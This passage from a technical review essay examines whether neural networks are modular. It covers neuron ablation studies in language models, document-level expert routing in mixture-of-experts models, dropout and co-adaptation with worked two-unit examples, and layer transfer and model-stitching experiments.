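| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
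| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the difference between domains is still statistically significant, but the overlap is almost as high across domains as within them. Han and colleagues note that larger selections overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent, so chance does not explain an overlap of 10.2 per cent. They also suggest that the less important neurons are less specialised and serve many tasks, which fits the ablation results better. They did not test the neurons beyond the top 5 per cent, which may be more mixed still.

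The size of the damage also depends on the method of ablation. Giving neurons the activations from the alternative problem feeds the model misleading information. When Han and colleagues instead set the top 0.1 per cent of neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, performance within each domain fell by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning, and performance on tasks in other domains fell by less than 1 point. The damage was still selective, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons. They carry information that helps determine the answer, but they are far from the whole mechanism for a domain.

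### Is metabolic cost unnecessary for specialisation?

Neurons in a language model specialise even though nothing in the model's loss penalises the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues argue that their results count against the need to save energy as a necessary cause of specialisation. That need might explain specialisation in the human brain, which uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, so a brain could save some by using a different small group of neurons for each kind of task.

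The logic is sound, since one case of specialisation without metabolic constraints is enough to show that they are not always necessary, though not that they are unimportant in brains. The argument also requires specialisation in the brain and the language model to be comparable, but the brain's networks occupy distinct regions, whereas the model's specialised neurons mostly lie side by side in the same layers. Metabolic constraints could still be necessary for dividing most of a brain into specialised regions, even if a small fraction of neurons would specialise without them.

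The brain side of the comparison is disputed. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that critics think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain imaging, and that others doubt whether linguistic form and the use of language can be separated at all. A language model is also not a fully independent second case, because it learns from text written by people. If human thought falls into domains, the model may learn some of that division from the text.

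Han and colleagues suggest that interference alone may be enough to produce modules, without pressure from metabolic cost. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, and guesses about motives and the path of a bullet, all at once. If the representations for these tasks are mixed, they could disrupt one another, and learning about one subject could overwrite what the model had learned about another.

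They did not test this. The smaller multitask networks described earlier are evidence against it as a general rule, since they stayed largely mixed without a penalty or noise. Language models may differ because they learn far more tasks, or because of some other feature of their training. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap throughout training, or by training otherwise identical models on text that covers fewer subjects.

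### Language-selective units and the choice of measure

Han and colleagues built on studies that use a method from brain imaging called a localiser. The experimenter presents two kinds of input that differ in one respect and selects the units whose activity differs most between them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies this method to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selects the top 1 per cent of units. It reports that several kinds of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, rely on the same units, which supports the idea of a shared grammatical component. Evidence for reasoning components is less consistent. According to Han and colleagues, an earlier study by AlKhamissi and colleagues found language-selective neurons that the models needed for language tasks, but got mixed results when it looked for reasoning neurons in the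 same way.

Results of this kind can depend on how researchers identify important neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a test of 17 models in which researchers ablated neurons that seemed selective for Chinese or English. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but ablating the English-selective ones had no significant selective effect in 12 of the 17. This asymmetry reversed when the researchers scored the neurons another way. The only conclusion supported by both methods was that most models have some localisable structure specific to a language.

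The boundaries between domains may also depend on which localisers and tasks are used. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested eight localisers and found that different ones can pick out different subnetworks. It also presents evidence that reasoning about other minds and working out what a speaker means from context are functionally integrated in language models. The first belongs to Han and colleagues' social domain, while the second is part of using language. Han and colleagues' eight language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word meanings, where a clean separation from social reasoning is easier to find.

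### Finding modules without naming the tasks

All these methods begin with functions that the researcher has chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm find the functions as well as the neurons. They recorded how active each neuron was on each of many text samples, in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The result is a large table with a row for every neuron and a column for every sample. The algorithm divides both rows and columns into K groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of samples, so as to maximise

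average activity within the pairs × balance of their sizes

It moves one neuron at a time to the group that gives the highest value, then does the same for the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The balance term prevents it from putting nearly everything in one group.

The groups correspond to recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues raised K from 10 to 20, the programming group split into groups for debugging and software systems, among others. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 groups, a simple classifier given only each group's average activity identified a sample's category with 82 per cent accuracy. An ordinary clustering method, k-means, reached 79 per cent.

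These results show that neurons differ in which subjects activate them, but they are weak evidence for modules. The researcher sets the number of groups, K, and the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one group, so it would return K groups of similar size even from a model with no modules. The algorithm also maximises activity within the groups, so high activity there is not independent evidence of modules. Running the method on shuffled activations would show how much structure it finds by chance. The evidence also comes from measuring activity rather than ablating neurons, so a group may be active on mathematical text without being necessary for mathematics.

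### Experts that can work alone

If a model contains a module for mathematics, it should still be able to do mathematics after much of the rest is removed. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to this test because they already consist of many parts. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few small feed-forward networks, called experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model of this type with 128 experts per layer, one of which processed every token. The model had 14 billion parameters and used about 1 billion of them for each token.

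They then chose a subject, ranked the experts by how much the router used them on examples from that subject, and deleted all but the top-ranked ones. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by about 10 points when a quarter of the experts were kept and by about 15 when an eighth were kept. A more sophisticated selection method did not prevent the decline.

The way the router divides the work explains much of this. Experts in the standard model specialised in features such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than in subjects. A text on any subject contains all of these features, so it needs most of the experts.

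Wang and colleagues changed this with a rule that applies to whole documents. For each token, the router calculates a probability for every expert. In a standard model, the token goes to the experts with the highest probabilities. In EMO, the router first averages the probabilities over all tokens in the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool. It then rescales each token's probabilities within the pool to add up to 1 and sends the token to its top experts there.

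Take a document of two tokens, four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of A and B. Token 1 goes to A as before, but token 2, which a standard router would send to D, now goes to B. Most documents stick to one subject, so over many documents this rule tends to group experts that are useful for the same subject, without anyone having to label the subjects.

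The rule conflicts with a loss that mixture-of-experts models usually include to encourage equal use of all experts. If the training program calculates this loss over only a few documents at a time, the loss pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, and training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues calculated usage over many more documents, so that different documents could balance one another.

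The size of the pool also had to vary during training. An early version trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts, but only 33.6 with all 128 and 29.6 with eight, because it had adapted to working with exactly 32. Wang and colleagues then drew a random pool size between eight and 128 for each document, and the scores rose to 37.0 with 32 experts, 38.1 with 128 and 33.7 with eight.

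In the final model, keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the score by only about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The experts now specialised in subjects such as health, politics and film reviews. A single prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose a suitable set of experts to keep.

Wang and colleagues say the full model matches the standard one. The differences are small, but they mostly go in one direction.

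| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is better only on MMLU. In a pair of models trained on about an eighth as much text, EMO is again ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four. This suggests a small loss in performance rather than random variation.

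The benefit also depends on the test covering a coherent subject. The averages leave out MMLU's miscellaneous category, "other". In the models trained on less text, small sets of EMO's experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the abilities are localised, since a miscellaneous test needs experts from many groups.

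Applying the rule late in training produced part of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule for the last 50 billion. Keeping only a quarter of its experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the model that had followed the rule throughout. Standard training had not grouped the experts by subject, but they could still be regrouped.

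The EMO results do not directly contradict those of Han and colleagues, whose six models were all dense, meaning they had no separate experts. The two studies also apply different standards. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that matter more for one domain than for others, and found them after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues tested whether part of a model could handle a subject without the other parts, and found that ordinary training did not make this possible. Even EMO's subsets are not fully self-contained, since they keep the model's attention layers and the expert that processes every token.

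### Specialised neurons and a shared core

Some neurons seem to be necessary for almost everything a model does. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for them using four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They defined neurons more broadly than Han and colleagues did, including channels in the attention layers. They selected neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero.

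In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, silencing 90 neurons out of more than a million reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Silencing 90 random neurons lowered the MMLU score only from 71.3 to 70.6 per cent. Repeating the search with other sets of prompts turned up mostly the same neurons. Holding the 90 neurons at their average activity was as harmful as silencing them, so they do more than supply a constant signal.

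Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25 per cent, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers that the benchmark can mark. It may still have some of its knowledge. Qwen3-8B's scores also fell to zero, but its ability to predict ordinary text declined only moderately. In the Llama model, that ability collapsed too.

Attribution patching could easily miss neurons like these. Ji and colleagues found that these neurons are strongly active and vary little from token to token. A neuron with nearly the same activation in both versions of a problem gets a score close to zero, even if the model can't work without it. The method is designed to find what distinguishes one answer from another, so it leaves out much of what all the tasks have in common. The tasks could therefore have separate sets of top-scoring neurons and still all depend on a shared core.

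Language models are modular in the sense that some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for others, and these kinds of task correspond roughly to human categories. The specialisation is a matter of degree, and is clearest for language and for the small fraction of neurons that most influence the answer. Ordinary language models do not consist of parts that can each do a job alone. There is also little evidence that they are structurally modular, because none of these studies measured whether the specialised neurons connect mainly to one another. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier have simpler wiring, but their small circuits still connect to the rest of the model.

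Even parts trained to work alone may not work as well when they are put back into the full model. Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further as a separate model, and then put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts had alone.

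## What is co-adaptation, and does dropout turn it into modularity?

A part of a network can do a recognisable job and still depend on the parts around it, as the retrained experts in the previous section seemed to. This dependence on particular other parts is called co-adaptation. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) tried to prevent it with dropout, a training method that turns off randomly chosen units on each example. In later experiments, dropout also raised modularity scores, but a network with a higher score does not always have separate modules.

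### When do partners become a problem?

Hinton and colleagues call hidden units feature detectors, because each one becomes active when a certain pattern appears in its input. A detector is co-adapted when it helps only alongside several other specific detectors. The hidden units of the rotated copying network in the first section are co-adapted, because an output is correct only when their contributions combine to cancel the unwanted input.

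Hinton and colleagues were concerned with overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. A large network with few training examples can fit them almost perfectly with many different settings of its weights. In most of these settings, the detectors work well together only on the training examples. For instance, one unit may correct another's mistakes on the training images but not on new ones.

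Co-adaptation can cause overfitting when unwanted inputs cancel only on the training data. In the rotated copying network, they cancel for every possible pair of numbers, so the network makes no errors on new examples.

### How dropout works

The method adds a random choice to ordinary gradient descent:

1. Take a training example and set the output of each hidden unit to zero with probability 0.5.
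2. Compute the output of the remaining network and the gradient of the loss.
3. Use this gradient to adjust the remaining network's weights.
4. Restore the silenced units and make a new random choice for the next example.

All the units are active after training, about twice as many as during it, so Hinton and colleagues halve every hidden unit's outgoing weights. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, use an equivalent method. They double the outputs of the surviving units during training and leave the weights alone afterwards. Each unit's output during training is then either zero or twice its normal value, and the average stays the same. Dropout is therefore a form of multiplicative noise, which grows in proportion to a unit's activity.

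When dropout removes each unit with probability one half, the other units that a given unit works with are often absent. If a unit is useful only alongside ten specific others, all ten are present in only about one presentation in 1,024. Gradient descent therefore favours features that are useful alongside many different sets of units.

Hinton and colleagues give a second explanation of why dropout might work. A network with N hidden units contains 2^N smaller networks, one for each choice of units to keep, all sharing the same weights. Averaging the predictions of different networks usually reduces error. For a network with one hidden layer that outputs class probabilities, using all the units with halved weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the 2^N predictions. So dropout could improve accuracy through averaging even if co-adaptation were harmless.

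### The results of 2012

The original experiments covered images, speech and text.

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, number of test errors | 160 | 110 |
| Handwritten digits, pre-trained network | 118 | 92 |
| Speech recognition (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
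| News documents in 50 classes (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The ImageNet and speech results were records at the time, though the figures are now mainly of historical interest. A team from Hinton's university won the main image recognition contest of 2012 by a surprisingly large margin, and according to Helmbold and Long, Hinton credited dropout with much of that success.

The improvement in the first row is larger than the effect of dropout alone, because the 160 errors are the best result others had published for a standard network, not a matched control. Hinton and colleagues also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, which let them start with a very high learning rate. With these changes and dropout in the hidden layers, the network made about 130 errors. Dropping a random 20 per cent of the pixels as well reduced this to 110. The second row is a closer comparison because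 both figures come from fine-tuning the same pre-trained network.

Lower error rates do not show that dropout reduced co-adaptation. To look for more direct evidence, Hinton and colleagues visualized the first-layer features of networks trained to recognize digits. The features learned with dropout looked like pen strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret. Hinton and colleagues say this confirms that dropout produces less co-adapted features. But the confirmation is weaker than they suggest, because a picture of a unit's incoming weights shows what the unit detects, not whether it would remain useful without the units it was trained with.

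### The comparison with sex

Hinton and colleagues noticed a similarity between dropout and a theory of sexual reproduction. Sex is a puzzle for biologists because it mixes two parents' genes and so breaks up combinations that work well. In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) proposed that sex shapes evolution partly through this disruption, because when gene combinations keep changing, selection favours variants that do well in many of them.

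Suppose one gene has variants A and a, and another has variants B and b. The table gives an organism's chance of survival with each combination, using invented numbers.

| | With B | With b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last column gives mixability, which *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) defines as the average fitness of all the combinations that contain a variant, counting each combination once however common it is. In an asexual population, offspring inherit the whole combination, so the combination of A with B takes over. In a sexual population where B and b are equally common, carriers of a survive more often than carriers of A, so a spreads.

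Variant a may not keep its advantage. B also has a higher average than b, so it spreads too, and once more than 62.5 per cent of the population carries B, A becomes the better variant again. Livnat and colleagues likewise say their mechanism operates while the population is still evolving, rather than after it has settled. Dropout differs because it keeps silencing every unit half the time, however well the units have come to work together.

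In simulations described in the Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010), sexual reproduction raised average fitness less than asexual reproduction did but raised mixability more. Hinton and colleagues interpret the theory in terms of robustness. A function that needs a large set of co-adapted genes may require many coordinated changes to improve, and a small change in the environment may destroy it. They consider it safer to have several ways of achieving the function, each with only a few co-adapted genes, even if none is the best possible. They compare the loss of fitness in a slightly changed environment to overfitting.

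The comparison also helps explain how a network can benefit from training only a tiny fraction of its 2^N subnetworks. Vasylenko and colleagues simulated populations of 2,000 individuals with 16 genes and two variants of each gene, which gives 65,536 possible combinations. Only 4.3 per cent of these occurred. Even so, when one variant of a gene had 1.1 per cent higher mixability than the other across all combinations, it spread more in 58 per cent of trials. When the difference was at least 8 per cent and the simulation excluded random variation in who reproduced, the better variant spread more in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. A variant's performance in a random sample of combinations was enough to indicate how it would perform in combinations that did not occur.

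Vasylenko and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the theory, say it helped motivate dropout. Hinton and colleagues describe the connection more modestly, as an "intriguing similarity". Either way, the connection is an analogy, so evidence about genes cannot show why dropout works in neural networks.

### Two units that carry the same signal

We can calculate what dropout changes in a network with just two units. Both units carry the same number x, the target is also x, and the output is w₁x + w₂x. Without dropout, any weights that add up to 1 produce exactly the target. With weights of 10 and −9, for example, the first unit contributes 10x and the second subtracts the excess 9x.

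Now let dropout set each unit independently to zero or double its value, with equal chance. For x = 1, the weights (10, −9) give four equally likely outputs:

| Units kept | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 − 18 = 2 | 1 |
| First only | 20 | 361 |
| Second only | −18 | 361 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 724/4 = 181. For any weights, the general formula is

expected squared error = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

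The first term is the error of the average output. The other two are the variance that the random silencing adds. With weights of (1, 0) the expected error is 1, and with (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.5. The minimum is 1/3, at (1/3, 1/3). These weights add up to only 2/3, which makes the average output slightly too small, but they reduce the variance by more than they increase the first term.

Dropout has removed the fragile dependence, since neither unit has to correct a large error made by the other. But it has not divided the work between them. Both units carry x and contribute equally to the output, so they are redundant. More copies would reduce the error further. With N units that all carry x, the best weight for each and the expected error are both 1/(N + 1), so ten copies give an error of 1/11, or about 0.09.

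The same formula shows that dropout does not penalise every kind of co-adaptation. The variance at an output is the sum of the squares of the contributions it receives, so weights such as (10, −9) are penalised heavily because their contributions are large and opposed. In the rotated copying network, the contributions are small, and the penalty from multiplicative noise is no larger than in the modular network, as the earlier table of noise penalties showed. Dropout in the hidden layer therefore favours neither network, although only the rotated network has co-adapted hidden units.

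In this example, the added variance looks just like an L2 penalty only because the units have an activity of 1. If their activity were 0.1 and the target stayed at 1, the weights would need to be ten times as large. The L2 penalty would then be a hundred times as large, while the variance from dropout would stay the same. Helmbold and Long prove that in deep networks, too, changing the scale of the inputs does not change how well the best networks under dropout fit the data.

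### Is resistance to silencing enough?

Dropout trains many smaller networks to give the right answer, and it also makes the full network less sensitive to the loss of units. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) separated these two effects in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*. They call the full network the parent and the networks produced by disturbing it the children. They call the collection a pseudo-ensemble because the children share weights, while the members of an ordinary ensemble are trained separately.

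In this alternative to dropout, only the parent learns from the correct labels. A second term in the loss penalises the difference between the parent's class probabilities and those a child gives after random silencing, so the children only have to agree with the parent.

On handwritten digits, networks trained in this way had an average error of 1.08 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent for standard dropout, a difference of about three images in the 10,000-image test set. Bachman and colleagues take this as evidence that preventing co-adaptation is an important part of dropout's success. The result also counts against averaging as the main explanation, because ordinary ensembles benefit when their members make different mistakes, whereas this penalty pushes the child networks towards the same outputs and works about as well as dropout.

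The evidence is limited because it comes from a single, easy task and equates co-adaptation with sensitivity to silencing. A network can become less sensitive because its units no longer rely on one another, or because it has spare copies of each one. The second happens in the two-unit example if only the full network has to match the target and training penalizes the variance that silencing causes. The error and penalty again add up to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂², and the best solution is again two copies. Bachman and colleagues derive a similar equivalence between their penalty and dropout for logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers.

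### Backups with negative weights

Helmbold and Long's results go against the claim that dropout prevents co-adaptation. They studied a data set with two examples. In one, the inputs and the target are all 0, and in the other they are all 1. Averaging the inputs fits both examples perfectly, so there is no obvious need for negative weights. Yet they prove that, in a network with enough hidden units, every solution that minimises dropout's expected error has at least one negative weight. The proof covers networks with two inputs, and also those with any number above 18 that suits their simplified architecture.

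The case of two inputs shows why. The hidden units in their construction come in pairs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The second unit has a weight of −1 from the first input, so it is active only when x₂ is larger than x₁. When both inputs are 1, dropout turns them into one of four combinations:

| Inputs after dropout | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
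| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ gives a steadier output than a plain sum of the inputs because it is the same whether one input survives or both do, while the plain sum varies with the number of survivors. With many copies of each hidden unit to average out the effect of dropout in the hidden layer, the expected error approaches 0.10. Helmbold and Long show that no network without negative weights can get below 0.125.

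They say that this use of negative weights is arguably a form of co-adaptation. The second hidden unit is adapted to the first. It is silent when both inputs are present, when the network relies on the first unit, and becomes useful when the first input is missing. By contrast, the units that worried Hinton and colleagues are useful only when their partners are present. Dropout discourages that dependence but can encourage a unit to act as a backup for another. An experimenter who silenced only the second unit of each pair in the trained network would see no effect on these two examples, and might wrongly conclude that the unit had no function.

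Helmbold and Long also found that dropout can make a network's expected error lower than its error without dropout. In one example, a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and all weights equal to 1 receives 1 and −1, and the target is 8. The inputs cancel, so the full network outputs 0, with a squared error of 64. Dropout silences each input and hidden unit with probability one half and doubles the values it keeps. If it silences only the second input, the output is 8. Averaged over all 16 ways of silencing the units, the squared error is 54. The effect of dropout on the loss therefore doesn't purely measure how much units depend on one another.

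These are exact results about the best possible weights for networks with squared error and units that output zero for negative sums. They refute the claim that dropout always produces units that are useful independently of one another, but they do not show how often gradient descent finds such backups on real data.

### Modularity scores with and without dropout

Dropout made networks more modular in experiments by two groups, though there is some reason to expect the opposite. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the paper from one group, points out that a unit should spread its incoming weights over many earlier units in case some of them are missing, which ought to blur any clusters. The other group, Lange and colleagues, made a similar prediction before their experiments.

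Filan and colleagues trained five networks with dropout and five without for each of the settings below. A low n-cut means a modular network. The "gap" is the n-cut of copies with shuffled weights minus that of the trained network, so a positive gap means the trained network is more clustered than its shuffled copies.

| Network and images | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout | Gap without dropout | Gap with dropout |
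|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 10.02 | 9.97 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Perceptron, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 8.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Perceptron, clothing | 9.88 | 9.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Perceptron, clothing, pruned | 8.69 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.69 | 10.69 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.27 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| Small convolutional, clothing | 10.64 | 10.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
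| Small convolutional, clothing, pruned | 10.38 | 9.97 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| VGG, photographs | 8.19 | 8.84 | −4.37 | −0.56 |
| VGG, photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 6.34 | −4.53 | 1.64 |

In the perceptrons, dropout roughly doubled or tripled the gap. It made little difference to the small convolutional networks, which did not become clearly more clustered than their shuffled copies in any setting. In VGG, dropout raised the n-cut on its own and lowered it only when combined with pruning. Much of the change in VGG's gap comes from the shuffled copies, whose n-cut rose from 3.60 to 7.98 in the pruned networks. Dropout must therefore have changed the sizes of the weights considerably, as well as their arrangement.

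Pruning seems to make the effect of dropout easier to see. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the weights that survived pruning in the perceptrons, the dropout networks had a much lower n-cut than after a full shuffle. The pattern of surviving connections therefore accounts for much of their clustering.

Dropout also affected clustering only when the network learned something, because it acts by changing the solutions that the network learns. On the random images that perceptrons could not learn, the n-cut after pruning was 9.31 with dropout and 9.34 without. Networks without dropout memorised the smaller set, but those with dropout reached an average accuracy of only 21 per cent and had a smaller gap, 0.16 compared with 0.41.

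### Clusters of copies

Lange and colleagues varied the probability of silencing a unit from 0.05 to 0.7 in their small digit classifiers. Dropout raised the modularity score Q, which they computed from the similarity between units, far more than an L1 or L2 penalty did. The effect was strongest when they measured similarity by how units respond to inputs, and it was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second.

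Q can rise because a network splits into more clusters or because the contrast between clusters grows. The number of clusters hardly changed, so Lange and colleagues conclude that the units within each cluster had become more alike. They describe these units as near-copies and suggest that when dropout silences one, another can supply similar information to the next layer. Copies also help in the two-unit calculation, where the error falls with each extra unit that carries x.

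They add that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. Units in a module interact, as the gates of an XOR circuit do, to compute something that none of them could compute alone. Near-copies in the same layer have no connections between them, and each does the same job. A measure based on similarity between units can't distinguish units that work together from redundant copies.

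Lange and colleagues think redundancy may also explain the lower n-cut in the networks of Filan and colleagues. This is plausible, because copies have similar incoming and outgoing weights, so sets of copies in neighbouring layers could form a cluster. But neither group tested it directly. One test would be to silence a single unit in a cluster, then the whole cluster. If the units are copies, losing one should do little harm. If losing the whole cluster damages one function and spares the others, the network would be functionally modular, with redundancy inside each module.

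A task with known parts would suit this test better than digit recognition. Dropout produced modular connections on the four unrelated functions that Qian and colleagues used, but they attribute this to the drawback of mixing inputs in nonlinear units, not to co-adaptation. Dropout can therefore help create real modules when a task is separable, but its effect on a modularity score is not evidence that it has.

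None of these experiments tested dropout in a language model. Hinton and colleagues proposed it for large networks with small training sets, where overfitting is severe. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so we can't infer what dropout would do in them from the original gains in accuracy or from the modularity scores of small image classifiers.

### Why independent units do not make independent groups

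Dropout pushes each unit to be useful without relying on any particular other unit. Modularity instead requires independence between groups of units, and units within a group may depend on one another completely. For instance, the XOR circuit built from four NAND gates fails if any gate is missing, but it is still a module. Pressure against all dependence between units would break up such a module along with harmful connections between modules.

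In the two-unit example, the effect of dropout depends heavily on whether it silences the units together. Suppose a single coin toss either silences both units or doubles both. With the weights (10, −9), the output is then 2 or 0, and the expected squared error is 1 instead of 181. The error would also be 1 for (1, 0) or any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. Silencing the units together therefore penalises only their combined contribution, regardless of how it is split between them. The units could remain fully co-adapted inside their group while the rest of the network learned to function without the group.

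Genes that lie near each other on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a tight cluster of them can be co-adapted and still survive recombination. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2010) argue in *Sex, mixability, and modularity* that sex is responsible for genes having separate effects on fitness, and they extend the argument to a hierarchy of genetic modules. Even if they are right, the analogy does not carry over directly to ordinary dropout, which silences each unit independently and so protects no group.

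Statistical independence between units also differs from statistical independence between groups. Suppose units a and b are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and unit c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Every pair of units is independent, so knowing only a or only b doesn't help predict c. But if a and b form one group and c forms another, the first group completely determines the second.

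Lange and colleagues compared units two at a time, a method that would find no connection between these groups. They acknowledge this and call such cases pathological, though XOR is a standard part of the tasks in this field. Measuring dependence between whole groups would avoid the problem, but they point out that such measures are sensitive to the number of units in each group, and it is not obvious how to correct for that.

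## How far do trained components depend on their particular partners?

Statistical measures give only indirect evidence of whether the parts of a network can work without one another. A more direct test is to move a component from its original partners to new ones and measure how much performance falls, both immediately and after retraining.

### An index of partner dependence

The result can be expressed as a simple index:

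partner dependence = performance with the original partner − performance with the best substitute

We can measure partner dependence with or without an adapter, a small trained layer that translates one component's signals into a form another can use. The copying networks from the first section show why both measurements are useful. The rotated network's second layer gives wrong outputs when it follows the modular network's first layer, but an adapter that rotates the signals by 45 degrees corrects them exactly. Partner dependence is large without the adapter and zero with it because the two first layers carry the same information in different formats. If the substitute first layer carried only x₁, no adapter could restore the second output.

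In practice, the "best substitute" is the best one the experimenter tried, so the index is an upper limit. A better substitute or a better-trained adapter might reduce it.

### Cutting a network in two

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. For every n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B from random weights.

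Accuracy could fall because the copied features were too specialised to the classes in A, or because the new upper layers failed to learn to work with frozen lower layers. To separate these causes, Yosinski and colleagues added a control in which they froze the first n layers of the B network and trained new upper layers on B again. The task had not changed, so specialisation could not cause a loss. They attribute any drop in this control to "fragile co-adaptation" between layers that had originally learned together.

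The intact networks had an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The table describes the change when the lower layers stayed frozen.

| Layers copied | From the same network (control) | From the network trained on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no loss | almost no loss |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| 4–5 | largest loss | larger loss |
| 6–7 | almost none | larger loss, reaching 8 points |

Yosinski and colleagues compare the two columns and conclude that most of the transfer loss comes from lost co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5 and from specialisation at layers 6 and 7. Specialisation caused more loss when the tasks were less similar. When one set contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, the transfer loss reached 25 points.

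In the control, the lower layers had not changed, so the original upper layers would still have given 62.5 per cent. Gradient descent failed to find upper layers that worked as well. The control therefore measures how hard a partner is to relearn, rather than how much information the lower layers contain. The drop in performance disappeared when the lower layers could also learn.

Networks that started with layers from the other set and then had all their layers retrained were 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained only on the target set. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since controls that trained for just as long did not improve as much.

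It is less clear why the middle of the network was the worst place to cut. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that a cut near the top leaves only one or two layers to relearn, which is easy. But they also used dropout only in the upper, fully connected layers, which may have weakened the dependence there. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also used a single architecture, with few runs at each depth because each network took over nine days to train.

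### Joining halves of different networks

Model stitching joins two already trained network halves and trains only an adapter between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They kept the upper layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and replaced its lower layers with those of other networks. One of these networks was also trained on ImageNet, another was trained to recognise places, and a third was trained on both tasks. The adapter was a set of linear filters trained on ImageNet images.

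AlexNet had an accuracy of 57 per cent (an error of 43 per cent) with its own lower layers. With the first four layers from the other ImageNet network, its accuracy was 54 per cent, so the index is 57 − 54 = 3 points. The table gives the index for every substitute.

| Layers replaced | ImageNet network | Places network | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
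| 1–3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 1–5 | 7 | 22 | 9 |

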